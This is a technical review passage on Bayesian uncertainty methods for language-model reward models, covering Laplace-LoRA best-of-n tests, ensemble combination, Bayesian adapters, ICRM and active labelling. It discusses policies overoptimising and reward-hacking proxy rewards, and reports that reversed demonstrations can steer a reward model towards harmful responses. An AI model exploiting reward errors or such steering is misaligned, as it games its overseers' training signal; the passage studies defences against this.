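For the test, the policy produced 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, 12.5 million in total. The proxy scored them with and without a penalty for uncertainty:

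$$\tilde r = r - k\sqrt{\Lambda} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde r = r - k\Lambda.$$

Here $r$ is the trained adapter's reward. The main experiments used coefficients of 1, 3, 5 and 10, and further ones went up to 30. (In the paper, the subscripts for the two penalised rewards are the wrong way round.)

Drawing new responses for every $n$ would have been expensive, so Yang and colleagues reused the same 12,500 with an unbiased estimator. For each prompt, it sorts the $N$ responses from the lowest to the highest selection score and calculates

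$$\hat R(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} p_i\, g_i, \qquad p_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the gold score of the $i$-th response in this order, and $p_i$ is the probability that this response has the highest selection score in a random group of $n$. With four responses and $n = 2$, there are six possible groups. The top response ranks first in three of them, the second in two and the third in one, so their gold scores get weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

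The top response always has a weight of $n/N$, so at $n = 12{,}500$ the estimate depends on one response per prompt, 1,000 in all. If their gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average has a small standard error of about 0.03.

But this error covers only the choice of prompts, not the chance variation between trained reward models, which affected overoptimisation in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues mention training their ensembles with different seeds, but they don't mention repeating the single-adapter experiment.

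### Results with one adapter

Without a penalty, the gold score rose at first and then declined at high $n$, while the proxy score kept rising. Yang and colleagues report considerably better gold results with the Laplace penalty. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at low KL divergence. The paper plots normalised rewards but has no table of values, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with the improvements that Coste and colleagues report for full ensembles.

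This comparison isolates the effect of uncertainty better than most ensemble experiments do, because both versions use the same adapter and candidate responses and differ only in the penalty. Any improvement must come from how $\Lambda$ changes the ranking.

A penalty on extreme responses could help even if it had no connection to the training data, so a benefit from penalizing $\Lambda$ doesn't show that $\Lambda$ identifies the responses with the largest errors. A useful control would replace $\Lambda$ with a simpler quantity, such as the response's length or the squared norm of its gradient. If the control worked as well, the fitted covariance would be adding little. Yang and colleagues also don't report a rank correlation between $\Lambda$ and the proxy's error, which they could have calculated from the gold scores.

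They also see it as a promising sign that the penalty grew at higher KL divergence, as it should if selection favours unfamiliar responses. In the one-feature example, however, a response's standard deviation is always 22% of its reward, so selecting for high rewards raises the uncertainty even if the rewards are all correct.

### Larger coefficients

At coefficients up to 30, both penalties eventually made the results worse, but the standard-deviation penalty suffered more. The one-feature example suggests a reason. Its standard-deviation penalty gives a score of $\varphi(1 - 0.22k)$, which preserves the ranking if $k$ is below 4.5 and reverses it completely above that. The variance penalty gives $\varphi - 0.048\,k\varphi^2$, which favours moderate values. If the candidates have feature values from 0 to 5, the two penalties select the following:

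| Coefficient $k$ | $\varphi$ selected with the standard-deviation penalty | $\varphi$ selected with the variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.3 |

With many features, the change would be less abrupt, because some responses earn high rewards from features that the data determine well. The penalties would still differ visibly among responses with low uncertainty, where the variance penalty has almost no effect but the standard-deviation penalty can remain large.

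The two penalties also differ in strength at the same $k$. For two responses with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard-deviation penalty changes their relative scores by $k(s_1 - s_2)$, and the variance penalty changes them by $k(s_1 - s_2)(s_1 + s_2)$. The variance penalty is therefore weaker whenever the two standard deviations sum to less than 1. With standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 and $k = 10$, the changes are 1.0 and 0.3 in magnitude. The variance penalty may have been more robust partly because $k = 30$ was a milder setting for it.

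A developer would need to choose $k$ without a gold model to check whether the penalty is too strong, so a penalty that tolerates large $k$ has a practical advantage. But a fair comparison would give each penalty its own range of $k$ and match the penalties on how often they change the selected response.

### Laplace-LoRA combined with an ensemble

Yang and colleagues also trained several adapters with different initial weights and data orders, and fitted a separate posterior around each. By default, they average the members' rewards to get the ensemble's reward. The ensemble without Laplace significantly outperformed the single adapter, and penalising the Laplace uncertainty improved the results further.

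To combine the posteriors, they treat the members' rewards as independent Gaussians. For $m$ members with rewards $r_i$ and Laplace variances $\Lambda_i$, the variance of the mean is then

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^m \Lambda_i.$$

The combined variance from this formula doesn't depend on how far apart the members' rewards are. If two members assign rewards of 2 and 6 to a response, each with a variance of 1, the combined variance is 0.5, the same as if both had assigned a reward of 4.

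*Mixtures of Laplace Approximations* takes a different approach to combining networks, as the full title *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) indicates. In an equally weighted mixture, each member is a possible description of the truth, so disagreement counts as uncertainty:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \Lambda_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

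For the rewards of 2 and 6, this gives $1 + 4 = 5$, ten times the variance from averaging.

The formula for averaging would be right if the members were independent measurements of the same reward. But the difference between two members would then have a standard deviation of 1.4, so a gap of 4 would be surprising and would suggest that the Laplace variances are too small.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because the members learn from the same preference pairs on the same backbone. With five equally uncertain members, the formula reduces the variance to 20% of one member's, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it should be 60%. The reduction also weakens the penalty at the same coefficient, so a five-member ensemble with a variance penalty of $k = 5$ subtracts as much as a single adapter with $k = 1$.

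The mixture's added variance of 4 is meaningless if the rewards of 2 and 6 differ only by the members' arbitrary constants for that prompt. Subtracting each member's average reward over the candidate responses would prevent this. Averaging the Laplace variances also avoids the problem, but it leaves out the disagreement between members, which is what makes an ensemble useful for estimating uncertainty.

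The experiment therefore compares an ensemble's mean with and without a Laplace penalty. It doesn't compare the Laplace penalty with one based on the members' disagreement, so it cannot show which estimate is better. It also doesn't include fully trained reward models. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that Laplace-LoRA offers gains over ensembles refers to ensembles of rank-8 adapters on a 70-million-parameter backbone.

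The plots also do not compare the penalised single adapter directly with the unpenalised ensemble. One set shows a single adapter with and without Laplace, and the other shows a single adapter, an ensemble and an ensemble with Laplace. A direct comparison would show whether a posterior around one adapter can replace several adapters, which is the main practical reason to use the method.

### A reinforcement-learning claim without results

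According to the conclusion of the July 2024 version, the benefit also extends to reinforcement learning, where Laplace-LoRA achieves the highest gold reward without a KL penalty, but the paper contains no such result. Its only reinforcement-learning curves illustrate the problem of a policy overoptimising an ordinary proxy reward model. The appendix says it will give experimental details for reinforcement learning, but it gives them only for instruction tuning and reward-model training.

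The first version, from February 2024, does not contain this claim. In it, Yang and colleagues report only the best-of-n experiments with a single adapter, and they limit their conclusion to best-of-n sampling. They may have run a reinforcement-learning experiment later and left it out, but the claim cannot count as evidence until they publish the results. The first version appeared at an ICLR 2024 workshop and the later one at an ICML 2024 workshop.

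Reinforcement learning against the reward model has not been tested here. It would be a harder test, because the policy changes during training and can find responses whose rewards are wrong but whose gradients do not produce unusually high posterior variance. The linear approximation around the trained weights may also be less accurate for such responses.

### Laplace on the output layer

Later studies mostly apply the Laplace approximation to the output layer alone. With fixed features $h(x,y)$ and a reward of $w^\top h$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is $h$, so the linear approximation is exact. For an output layer with 512 weights, the full covariance has about 262,000 entries, which is small enough that K-FAC is unnecessary.

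*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues for restricting the posterior to the output layer. A pretrained model's features are useful for many tasks, whereas the output weights depend entirely on the preference data, so most uncertainty about the reward should lie in those weights. The argument is weaker if reward training also changes the features. In the multiple-choice experiments with Laplace-LoRA, nearly all the variation in the logits came from earlier layers. An output-layer posterior also gives low variance to any response whose features resemble those of the training data, even if those features don't capture the flaw that makes the response bad.

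*RewardUQ* lists Laplace-LoRA among existing methods but tests only an output-layer version. This version was the best method in most settings, but it did worse than small networks on a frozen backbone when the training data came from UltraFeedback. Its covariance uses the differences between the two responses' features, as the Bradley-Terry model requires, but omits the factor $p(1-p)$. Keeping that factor would require recalculating the whole sum every time the weights change.

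Without the factor, each pair adds at least four times too much curvature. In the one-feature example, the standard deviation at $\varphi = 1$ falls from 0.22 to 0.10. Rescaling could correct the average effect, but not the relative weights of the pairs. A comparison with $p = 0.99$ should add 25 times less curvature than one with $p = 0.5$ and the same features. RewardUQ's formula gives both the same weight.

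The printed formulas also use two different priors. RewardUQ trains the output layer on the average loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, which corresponds to a prior precision of $n\lambda$ for $n$ comparisons. But the covariance formula sums the curvature over all comparisons and adds a prior precision of only $\lambda$. With 62,000 comparisons and $\lambda = 0.01$, the two prior precisions are 620 and 0.01. If the code follows the formulas, weights that the data barely constrain get far too much variance.

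Uncertainty about the difference between responses is more useful than uncertainty about each reward, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) works with such a difference. Many reinforcement-learning methods raise or lower the probability of a response according to its advantage $A$, its reward minus the average reward of a group of responses. If the reward model's error reverses the sign of $A$, training pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The paper's method, SignCert-PO, calculates the smallest change in the output weights that would cause this reversal:

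$$\frac{|A|}{\|h - \bar h\|},$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. A Laplace posterior gives a Bayesian counterpart. It replaces the worst-case change with the probability of a reversal, and takes into account which weights the preference data determine well. The advantage then has the standard deviation

$$s = \sqrt{(h-\bar h)^\top H^{-1}(h-\bar h)},$$

with $H$ the curvature from the preference pairs plus the prior precision. An advantage of 1 has a 2.3% chance of having the wrong sign if $s = 0.5$, and a 16% chance if $s = 1$. Features common to the whole group cancel in $h - \bar h$, so they cannot inflate the uncertainty as they do in the penalties of Yang and colleagues.

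*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites the best-of-n results as part of its motivation but builds a different kind of Bayesian reward model. Apparently, no one has yet independently replicated the original experiment with Laplace-LoRA.

### Choosing comparisons to label

We can also use the curvature formula to find which new comparisons would narrow the posterior most. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies methods from experimental design, including D-optimal design, to the output layer. D-optimal design selects the comparisons that maximise the determinant of the Fisher information, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. A Bayesian variant includes the prior.

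Suppose the posterior precision is 20.7 for one weight and 1 for another. A comparison with $p = 0.5$ and a feature difference of 1 adds 0.25 to the precision of the corresponding weight. This raises the determinant of the precision matrix by 1.2% if the comparison involves the first weight and by 25% if it involves the second, so the rule selects the comparison involving the second weight for labeling.

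The results depend on whether the rule for choosing comparisons uses the labels already collected. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested several rules on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, requesting 50 labels at a time and averaging over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early on but then improved little. The version in this experiment did not adapt to the labels, so it could not focus on comparisons that were still difficult for the reward model. The paper's own rule, which combines a term for diverse features with one for uncertain predictions, was consistently more accurate. RewardUQ's simplified covariance also ignores the predictions, because it omits $p(1-p)$.

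The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that such rules often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) tested an output-layer posterior on a language model the same size as Yang and colleagues' proxy. They trained the last two layers of Pythia-70M, about 6 million weights, but treated only the roughly 512 weights of the output layer as uncertain. The labels came from another reward model, PairRM, rather than from people.

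For each prompt, the policy generates several responses. The method draws rewards from the posterior and takes the response with the highest reward. It then picks a second response to compare with the first, using one of two criteria or a weighted combination of both. "Sparring" favours responses with a high predicted chance of winning, while "MaxVar" favours the response for which the outcome of the comparison is most uncertain under the posterior. In the baseline, the two responses to be labelled are chosen at random.

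| Selection rule | Accuracy, 1,400 pairs (three runs) | Accuracy, 3,500 pairs (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Random responses | 56.1 ± 2.2% | 54.9% |
| MaxVar only | 59.6 ± 0.1% | 58.7% |
| Equal mixture | 59.7 ± 1.4% | 61.6% |
| Sparring only | 59.3 ± 0.1% | 63.5% |

All the Bayesian rules beat random selection, but the reward models were not very accurate, given that guessing would score 50%. The baseline was slightly less accurate with 3,500 pairs than with 1,400, so the single run with 3,500 pairs is weak evidence for exactly how large the advantage is.

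With more data, the rule that uses the posterior variance least performed best. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration becomes less valuable once the reward model is accurate enough. However, the improvement may not come from uncertainty at all, since Sparring compares responses that the reward model already rates highly, and such comparisons may be more informative than random ones. Running Sparring with the trained reward instead of rewards drawn from the posterior would show how much the Laplace approximation contributes.

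## Later Bayesian adapters and Bayesian reward models

Several newer methods also estimate a posterior over adapter weights. On classification tasks they are usually better calibrated than Laplace-LoRA, but the advantage depends on the dataset and the measure. Rescaling a single adapter's confidence often works about as well. Samplawski and colleagues published the main comparison, a benchmark called the Bayesian Adaptation Gym, in June 2026. It includes no reward models. Other researchers have built Bayesian reward models in which the network itself outputs how uncertain a preference is.

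### BLoB, training-free Bayesianisation and ScalaBL

Laplace-LoRA fits its Gaussian after fine-tuning has ended. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, learn the Gaussian during fine-tuning instead. Each entry of the adapter matrix $A$ has a mean and a standard deviation, while $B$ remains an ordinary matrix. At every training step, BLoB draws random numbers $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and uses the weights

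$$W = W_0 + B\,(A_\mu + A_\sigma \odot \epsilon),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Training adjusts $B$, $A_\mu$ and $A_\sigma$ together to maximise

$$\log p(D \mid W) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(A)\,\|\,p(A)\big).$$

$q$ is the learned Gaussian and $p$ is a standard normal prior. The first term favours small standard deviations where noise would worsen the predictions, and the second pulls each standard deviation towards 1.

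For a single weight whose loss has curvature $h$, the best variance is $\beta/(h+\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$ and $h = 99$, the standard deviation is 0.1, the same as the Laplace approximation gives with a prior precision of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the standard deviation falls to 0.03. BLoB and the Laplace approximation differ when the loss isn't quadratic, because BLoB averages the loss over sampled weights and can move the mean to improve that average.

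Training-free Bayesianisation (TFB), from Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, starts from a finished adapter. It decomposes $B$ into $U\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,V^\top$ and rewrites the adapter as the product of $B' = U\,\mathrm{diag}(s)$ and $A' = V^\top A$, which leaves its output unchanged. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma_q/s_i$ to every entry in row $i$ of $A'$. Because $B'$ multiplies that row by $s_i$, the singular values cancel, and the noise in the full weight matrix is $\sigma_q U E$, where $E$ contains independent standard normal numbers. (In the Gym's description, $\sigma_q/s_i$ is a variance, but the noise is then not isotropic, as the same description requires.)

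A single number, $\sigma_q$, sets the amount of noise in all layers. A binary search finds the largest $\sigma_q$ that keeps the negative log-likelihood on a chosen "anchor" dataset within a set tolerance of its original value. Samplawski and colleagues used the training data as the anchor and a relative tolerance of 0.003. If the adapter has memorised its training answers, the original negative log-likelihood is close to zero, so a 0.3% change in it allows very little noise.

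ScalaBL places the uncertainty in a much smaller space. It inserts a vector of $r$ random numbers between the two adapter matrices:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s_\mu + s_\sigma \odot \epsilon)\,A.$$

ScalaBL maximises the same kind of training objective as BLoB. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and an adapter of rank 8, it learns 8 standard deviations, compared with 32,768 for BLoB. ScalaBL learns only point estimates of $A$ and $B$, so its posterior covers only the scale of each of the adapter's 8 directions. Four of the Gym's five authors also developed ScalaBL.

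### Unfamiliar combinations of features

These simplifications can remove the uncertainty that matters most for a reward model. Consider again a model that adds one weight if an answer is long and another if it is polite, trained on data in which every long answer is also polite. Suppose that each weight has a prior variance of 1 and that the data contribute a curvature of 99 to the sum of the two weights. For a single linear layer, the formulas give the following standard deviations of the reward:

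| Posterior | Long, polite answer | Long, rude answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian, with correlations | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| BLoB, $\beta = 1$ | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| TFB, $\sigma_q = 0.1$ | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| ScalaBL, one direction with equal weights | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The exact posterior assigns seven times as much uncertainty to the unfamiliar combination as to the familiar one, while BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL assign it less. BLoB stores no correlations between weights, so it cannot represent the fact that the data determine only their sum. TFB's noise depends only on the length of the input vector, which is shorter for a rude answer because it has one feature fewer. In ScalaBL, the rude answer activates the learned direction half as strongly and so gets half the standard deviation.

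An ensemble of adapters would disagree about the rude answer, because training never changes the difference between the two random starting weights in $A$. In a deep network, other layers also affect the uncertainty, so the example does not predict how these methods would behave in practice. But optimising a policy can produce such combinations, for instance by making answers longer without the qualities that accompanied length in the training data.

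### Results under one protocol

The Gym includes the older text tasks, medical images, mathematical diagrams, plotted curves to match with equations, and logic circuits whose output the model must work out. Some of the new tasks leave much more room for improvement than the older ones. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the circuits from 38.7% to 84.2%, but on MathVerse, the diagram task, only from 50.2% to 51.3%.

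All methods used rank-8 adapters on Qwen3 models, trained for 5,000 steps of four examples each. Ensembles had ten adapters, and the methods that sample weights averaged ten predictions. Samplawski and colleagues took each method's other settings from its original implementation and averaged the results over four seeds. The table gives ECE in percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter models, and negative log-likelihood (NLL) for Winogrande, whose two-option questions most resemble preference pairs.

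| Method | ECE, ARC-Challenge | ECE, Winogrande small | ECE, SLAKE (medical images) | ECE, MathVerse | NLL, Winogrande small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 7.9 | 22.7 | 10.0 | 43.9 | 2.61 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.8 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 9.7 | 0.58 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 6.5 | 19.8 | 8.2 | 22.2 | 1.80 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 42.9 | 18.9 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 0.61 |
| BLoB | 3.0 | 10.8 | 4.9 | 17.1 | 0.61 |
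| TFB | 6.5 | 19.9 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 1.87 |
| ScalaBL | 3.6 | 12.5 | 3.7 | 15.3 | 0.65 |

Samplawski and colleagues consider BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL the most promising methods. Their tables support this more clearly for calibration (ECE) than for the overall quality of the probabilities (NLL). Across the 11 datasets with results at this model size, BLoB had a lower ECE than Laplace-LoRA on 8 but a lower NLL on only 5. ScalaBL had a lower ECE than Laplace-LoRA on 8 and a lower NLL on 7.

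TFB was close to the ensemble on three of the four datasets in the table and worse on MathVerse. On Winogrande, both had an NLL far above the 0.69 that guessing would give. This fits the suspicion that TFB can add little noise when the model has memorised the training answers.

Temperature scaling matched or beat the Bayesian methods in most columns. However, it needs a validation set, and on Winogrande it had 30,164 validation questions for choosing the temperature, while the adapters had only 640 training questions. On SLAKE, it did equally well with 355 validation questions.

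### Laplace-LoRA on larger models

On ARC-Challenge, Laplace-LoRA became less well calibrated as the model grew, while the other methods improved:

| ECE on ARC-Challenge | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 36.3 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 24.5 | 14.7 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 5.7 | 18.3 | 31.9 | 42.9 | 45.7 |

Laplace-LoRA on a 14-billion-parameter model answered 90.1% of the questions correctly. If the calibration error is entirely underconfidence, its average confidence was only about 44%. One possible cause is that a larger model gives more of its training answers a probability near 1, which widens the posterior. A poor choice of prior precision could have the same effect.

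Laplace-LoRA also lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge, by up to 3.4 points compared with the single adapter. With four options, averaging the probabilities can let an answer with a very uncertain logit overtake one with a higher mean logit. This cannot happen with two options, apart from sampling noise, and Laplace-LoRA's accuracy on Winogrande stayed within half a point of the single adapter's at every model size. Preference pairs also have two options, so a reward model should not lose accuracy this way.

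Underconfidence is also less harmful for a reward penalty than for classification, because a smaller penalty coefficient can compensate for a posterior that is uniformly too wide. The Gym's results do not show whether Laplace-LoRA assigns its largest variances to the responses with the largest errors.

### Small models and small datasets

The newer methods can also fail. On the small Winogrande set with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, BLoB had an ECE of 1.6 points, compared with 40.1 for a single adapter. But its accuracy was 50.1%, no better than guessing, while the single adapter reached 57.4%. A model that gives both options a probability of about 0.5 is almost perfectly calibrated even though it has learned nothing. ScalaBL had a similar problem with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. After training on 2,558 questions, its accuracy was 50.2%, compared with 62.3% for the single adapter.

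Regularisation towards the prior may have been too strong for these models, since the settings came from experiments with other backbones. This matters for reward models because the proxy models in overoptimisation experiments are often even smaller than these.

Samplawski and colleagues also varied the number of Winogrande training questions from 160 to 10,234. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the Bayesian methods helped most on the smaller sets, and at 10,234 questions every method had an ECE between 2.3 and 5.8 points. They conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when data are scarce. However, every run used the same number of training steps, so the model saw the smallest set 125 times and the largest about twice. Some of the benefit on small sets may therefore come from correcting the effects of repeated training on the same questions, rather than from representing the uncertainty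 that comes from having little data.

Changing the adapter rank had only a minor effect on the results, and experiments with Google's Gemma 3 gave a similar ranking of methods.

### Uncertainty on new subjects and in active learning

In a test on unfamiliar material, models trained on OpenBookQA science questions answered MMLU questions in biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the average NLL over the five subjects was 1.25 for both BLoB and ScalaBL and 1.26 for temperature scaling. TFB (1.43), Laplace-LoRA (1.46), the ensemble (1.55) and a single adapter (1.72) all did worse than uniform guessing, which would give 1.39.

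The best Bayesian methods did about as well as temperature scaling, so their low NLL is not evidence that they detected the unfamiliar subjects.

The active-learning experiment, in which Laplace-LoRA did poorly, separates uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about the answer. If sampled weights give predictions $p_1, \dots, p_S$ with average $\bar p$, and $H$ is entropy, the Bayesian methods request labels for the examples with the largest

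$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} H(p_i).$$

If one posterior sample gives a response a 90% chance of beating another and a second sample gives it a 10% chance, the score is 0.37. If both samples give it 50%, the score is 0, although the average prediction is the same. Applied to preference pairs, the rule would therefore skip comparisons that are uncertain only because labellers disagree.

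ScalaBL had the lowest NLL in this experiment, and TFB and the adapter ensemble also did well. BLoB did only about as well as dropout, despite its good calibration on the older tasks. But each method both chose its training examples and made the predictions, so a lower NLL could come from better predictions with few data rather than better selection. Samplawski and colleagues do not describe runs in which each method trains on randomly chosen examples, which would show how much the selection contributes.

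### From classification to rewards

Of the methods in the Gym, Laplace-LoRA and adapter ensembles have also been tested on reward models, by Yang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Zhai and colleagues. The Gym tests BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL only on classification.

Later Bayesian adapters would be simple to apply to reward models. The reward model would score each response with ten sampled sets of weights. The penalty would be the variance of a response's ten scores, after subtracting from each score that sample's average over the prompt's candidate responses. With ten samples, this variance has a relative error of about 47% if the scores are normally distributed. Yang and colleagues' best-of-n experiment would be a suitable test.

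*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* presents a recent variant of Laplace-LoRA that doesn't require training an adapter. It attaches an adapter with $B = 0$ to a released model and uses training data only to estimate the curvature there, so the posterior mean is exactly the released model. Because $B$ is zero, changing $A$ alone has no effect, so the data constrain only $B$, and $A$ keeps its prior variance. The same construction could in principle put a posterior around a fully trained reward model without changing its average scores, but the paper developed it for language models that generate text by filling in masked words.

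### A posterior from demonstrations

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (February 2026) describes a Bayesian reward model with no posterior over weights. Its method, called ICRM, places example comparisons in the prompt and asks the network to judge a new pair by the standard that they imply. The reward model has two outputs for each response, a utility $u$ and a confidence $s$. For a pair of responses, it combines them into

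$$\mu = \sigma(u_w - u_l), \qquad \tau = \mathrm{softplus}(s_w) + \mathrm{softplus}(s_l) + 1,$$

where $\mathrm{softplus}(s) = \log(1+e^s)$ is always positive. The probability that the first response wins then has a Beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(\tau+1)}$. With $\mu = 0.8$, the standard deviation is 0.16 at $\tau = 5$ and 0.06 at $\tau = 50$.

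Training raises the expected log probability of the observed preference, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the Beta distribution to a uniform one. The penalty has a weight of $\lambda/N$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, so more demonstrations permit more confidence. The paper proves that the best values for a training pair are

$$\tau^* = 2 + \frac{N}{\lambda}, \qquad \mu^* = \frac{1 + N/\lambda}{2 + N/\lambda}.$$

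With $\lambda = 0.1$ and 8 demonstrations, this is the posterior that would result from a uniform prior and 80 identical labels for the pair, although training uses only one label. The best $\tau$ also depends only on $N$ and $\lambda$, so it is the same whether labellers agree on a pair or are evenly split, and whether the topic is familiar or unfamiliar. A trained network may still give different confidences to different responses, but the objective doesn't train it to be less confident where its training data are scarce. The confidence therefore doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty in the way a Laplace posterior does.

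### Experiments on steering

The experiments fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B with up to 16 demonstrations per prompt. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference judgements, ICRM's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64, about equal to the 70.2% that a conventional reward model scored without demonstrations. Demonstrations made the conventional model slightly worse, which shows that ICRM had learned to use them.

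ICRM also followed demonstrations with reversed labels. On safety data, it reached up to 89% accuracy at choosing the response that the original labels rejected. Such demonstrations can therefore steer the reward model towards harmful responses, and the paper recommends restricting access to them.

Another experiment reversed a fraction of the demonstrations and checked whether the model chose the reversed preference on the same fraction of new pairs. The average difference was 9.9 percentage points with 8 demonstrations and 7.6 with 64. The paper calls this a calibration error, but it depends only on which response the model chooses. If 30% of the demonstrations are reversed and all the pairs are alike, a well-calibrated model should give the reversed preference a probability of 0.3 on every pair. It would then never choose the reversed preference, and its error would be 30 points. The measure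 also ignores $\tau$, so it doesn't test whether the Beta distributions have the right width.

In ablations, the KL penalty accounted for most of the improvement on this measure. With 32 demonstrations on a safety dataset, the error was 0.26 for ordinary Bradley-Terry training with demonstrations, 0.25 for ICRM without the penalty, 0.14 with a constant penalty and 0.10 with a penalty that weakens as demonstrations are added.

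### Reinforcement learning and overoptimisation

ICRM also provided the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. It used eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as demonstrations, and the training had no KL penalty on the policy. The table gives accuracy on the MATH500 test set.

| Reward used in training | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.2% |
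| Exact check of the answer | 50.4% |
| Conventional reward model | 51.4% |
| ICRM, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 50.2% |
| ICRM, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 53.8% |

The best version of ICRM did better than the exact check. However, with 500 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the paper mentions no repeated training runs. At the stronger penalty, ICRM did slightly worse than the conventional reward model.

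The reward in this experiment was $\mathrm{softplus}(s) \times u$, a confidence factor multiplied by the utility $u$, which the paper calls a heuristic. This is a problem because preference training determines $u$ only up to an additive constant. Suppose two responses both have a utility of 1, with confidence factors of 0.5 and 1. Their rewards are 0.5 and 1, so the more certain response gets the higher reward. Subtracting 2 from every utility leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, but the rewards become −0.5 and −1, so the less certain response now gets the higher reward. The formula therefore penalises uncertainty only when the utility is positive.

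The paper also claims that its theorem guarantees protection against overoptimisation. The theorem shows that the best predicted probability for a training pair stays below 1, so training does not push rewards apart indefinitely. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the preferred response's reward lead is at most 2.4 with one demonstration and 5.1 with 16.

That statement is about the reward model's fit to its own training pairs. It does not limit the rewards of new responses that a policy might find, or prevent the model from ranking a bad response above a good one. The paper reports no experiment that tracks a proxy score against a gold score as optimisation increases. The mathematics results show that a policy can improve under this reward, but not whether it would overoptimise later or more slowly than under a conventional reward.

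### Uncertainty in the output

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, also place uncertainty in the reward model's output. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* reports that they combine probabilistic output layers with ensembles to represent both disagreement in the labels and epistemic uncertainty. It also reports that the design improved RewardBench scores and produced better policies, both in best-of-n sampling and in training with PPO or direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. This design therefore has direct evidence from reward modelling, unlike BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL in the Gym.

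An output layer that predicts a mean and a variance can learn how much labellers' ratings differ, but more data would not reduce that variance. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues still need another measure, such as disagreement among ensemble members.

Learning such a variance from preference pairs is harder than learning it from ratings. A fixed reward lead of 1 gives a win probability of 0.73, and an uncertain lead with a mean of 2 and a variance of 7.6 gives about the same probability. A label for that pair cannot distinguish the two cases, yet an uncertainty penalty would treat them very differently. The learned variance therefore depends on how the network generalises from other pairs, or on additional data such as numerical ratings.

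## Memory and compute compared

Adapters save far more memory than computation. On a 7-billion-parameter reward model, five adapters take about a fifth of the memory of five separate models, but scoring a response still takes five passes through the network. With Laplace-LoRA, scoring a response takes about as much computation as two passes, after one extra pass through the training data.

The table compares the options for a reward model built on Llama2-7B, which has 6.74 billion weights. Each number is stored in 16 bits (two bytes). The training column gives the compute for one pass through the preference data, relative to training all the weights of one model. The scoring column gives compute in forward passes.

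| Method | Stored numbers | Training | Scoring a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full reward model | 13.5 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Five full reward models | 67 GB | 5 | 5 |
| Five output layers on one transformer | 13.5 GB + 0.04 MB | 1 | 1 |
| Five rank-8 adapters | 13.5 GB + 42 MB | 3.3 | 5 |
| Laplace-LoRA on one rank-8 adapter | 13.5 GB + 19 MB | 1.3 | 2 |

The last two columns are estimates from operation counts, so actual times will depend on the hardware and software.

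### Stored weights

Zhang and colleagues give the number of weights for an ensemble of $k$ members. If the transformer has $M$ weights, an output layer $L$ and an adapter $A$ (here a count, not the matrix), the totals are

$$k(M+L), \qquad M+kL, \qquad M+kL+kA$$

for separate models, output layers and adapters respectively. In Llama2-7B, $L$ is only 4,096. A rank-8 adapter has 65,536 weights for each attention matrix. Adapting the query and value matrices in all 32 layers therefore takes 4.2 million weights, or 8.4 MB.

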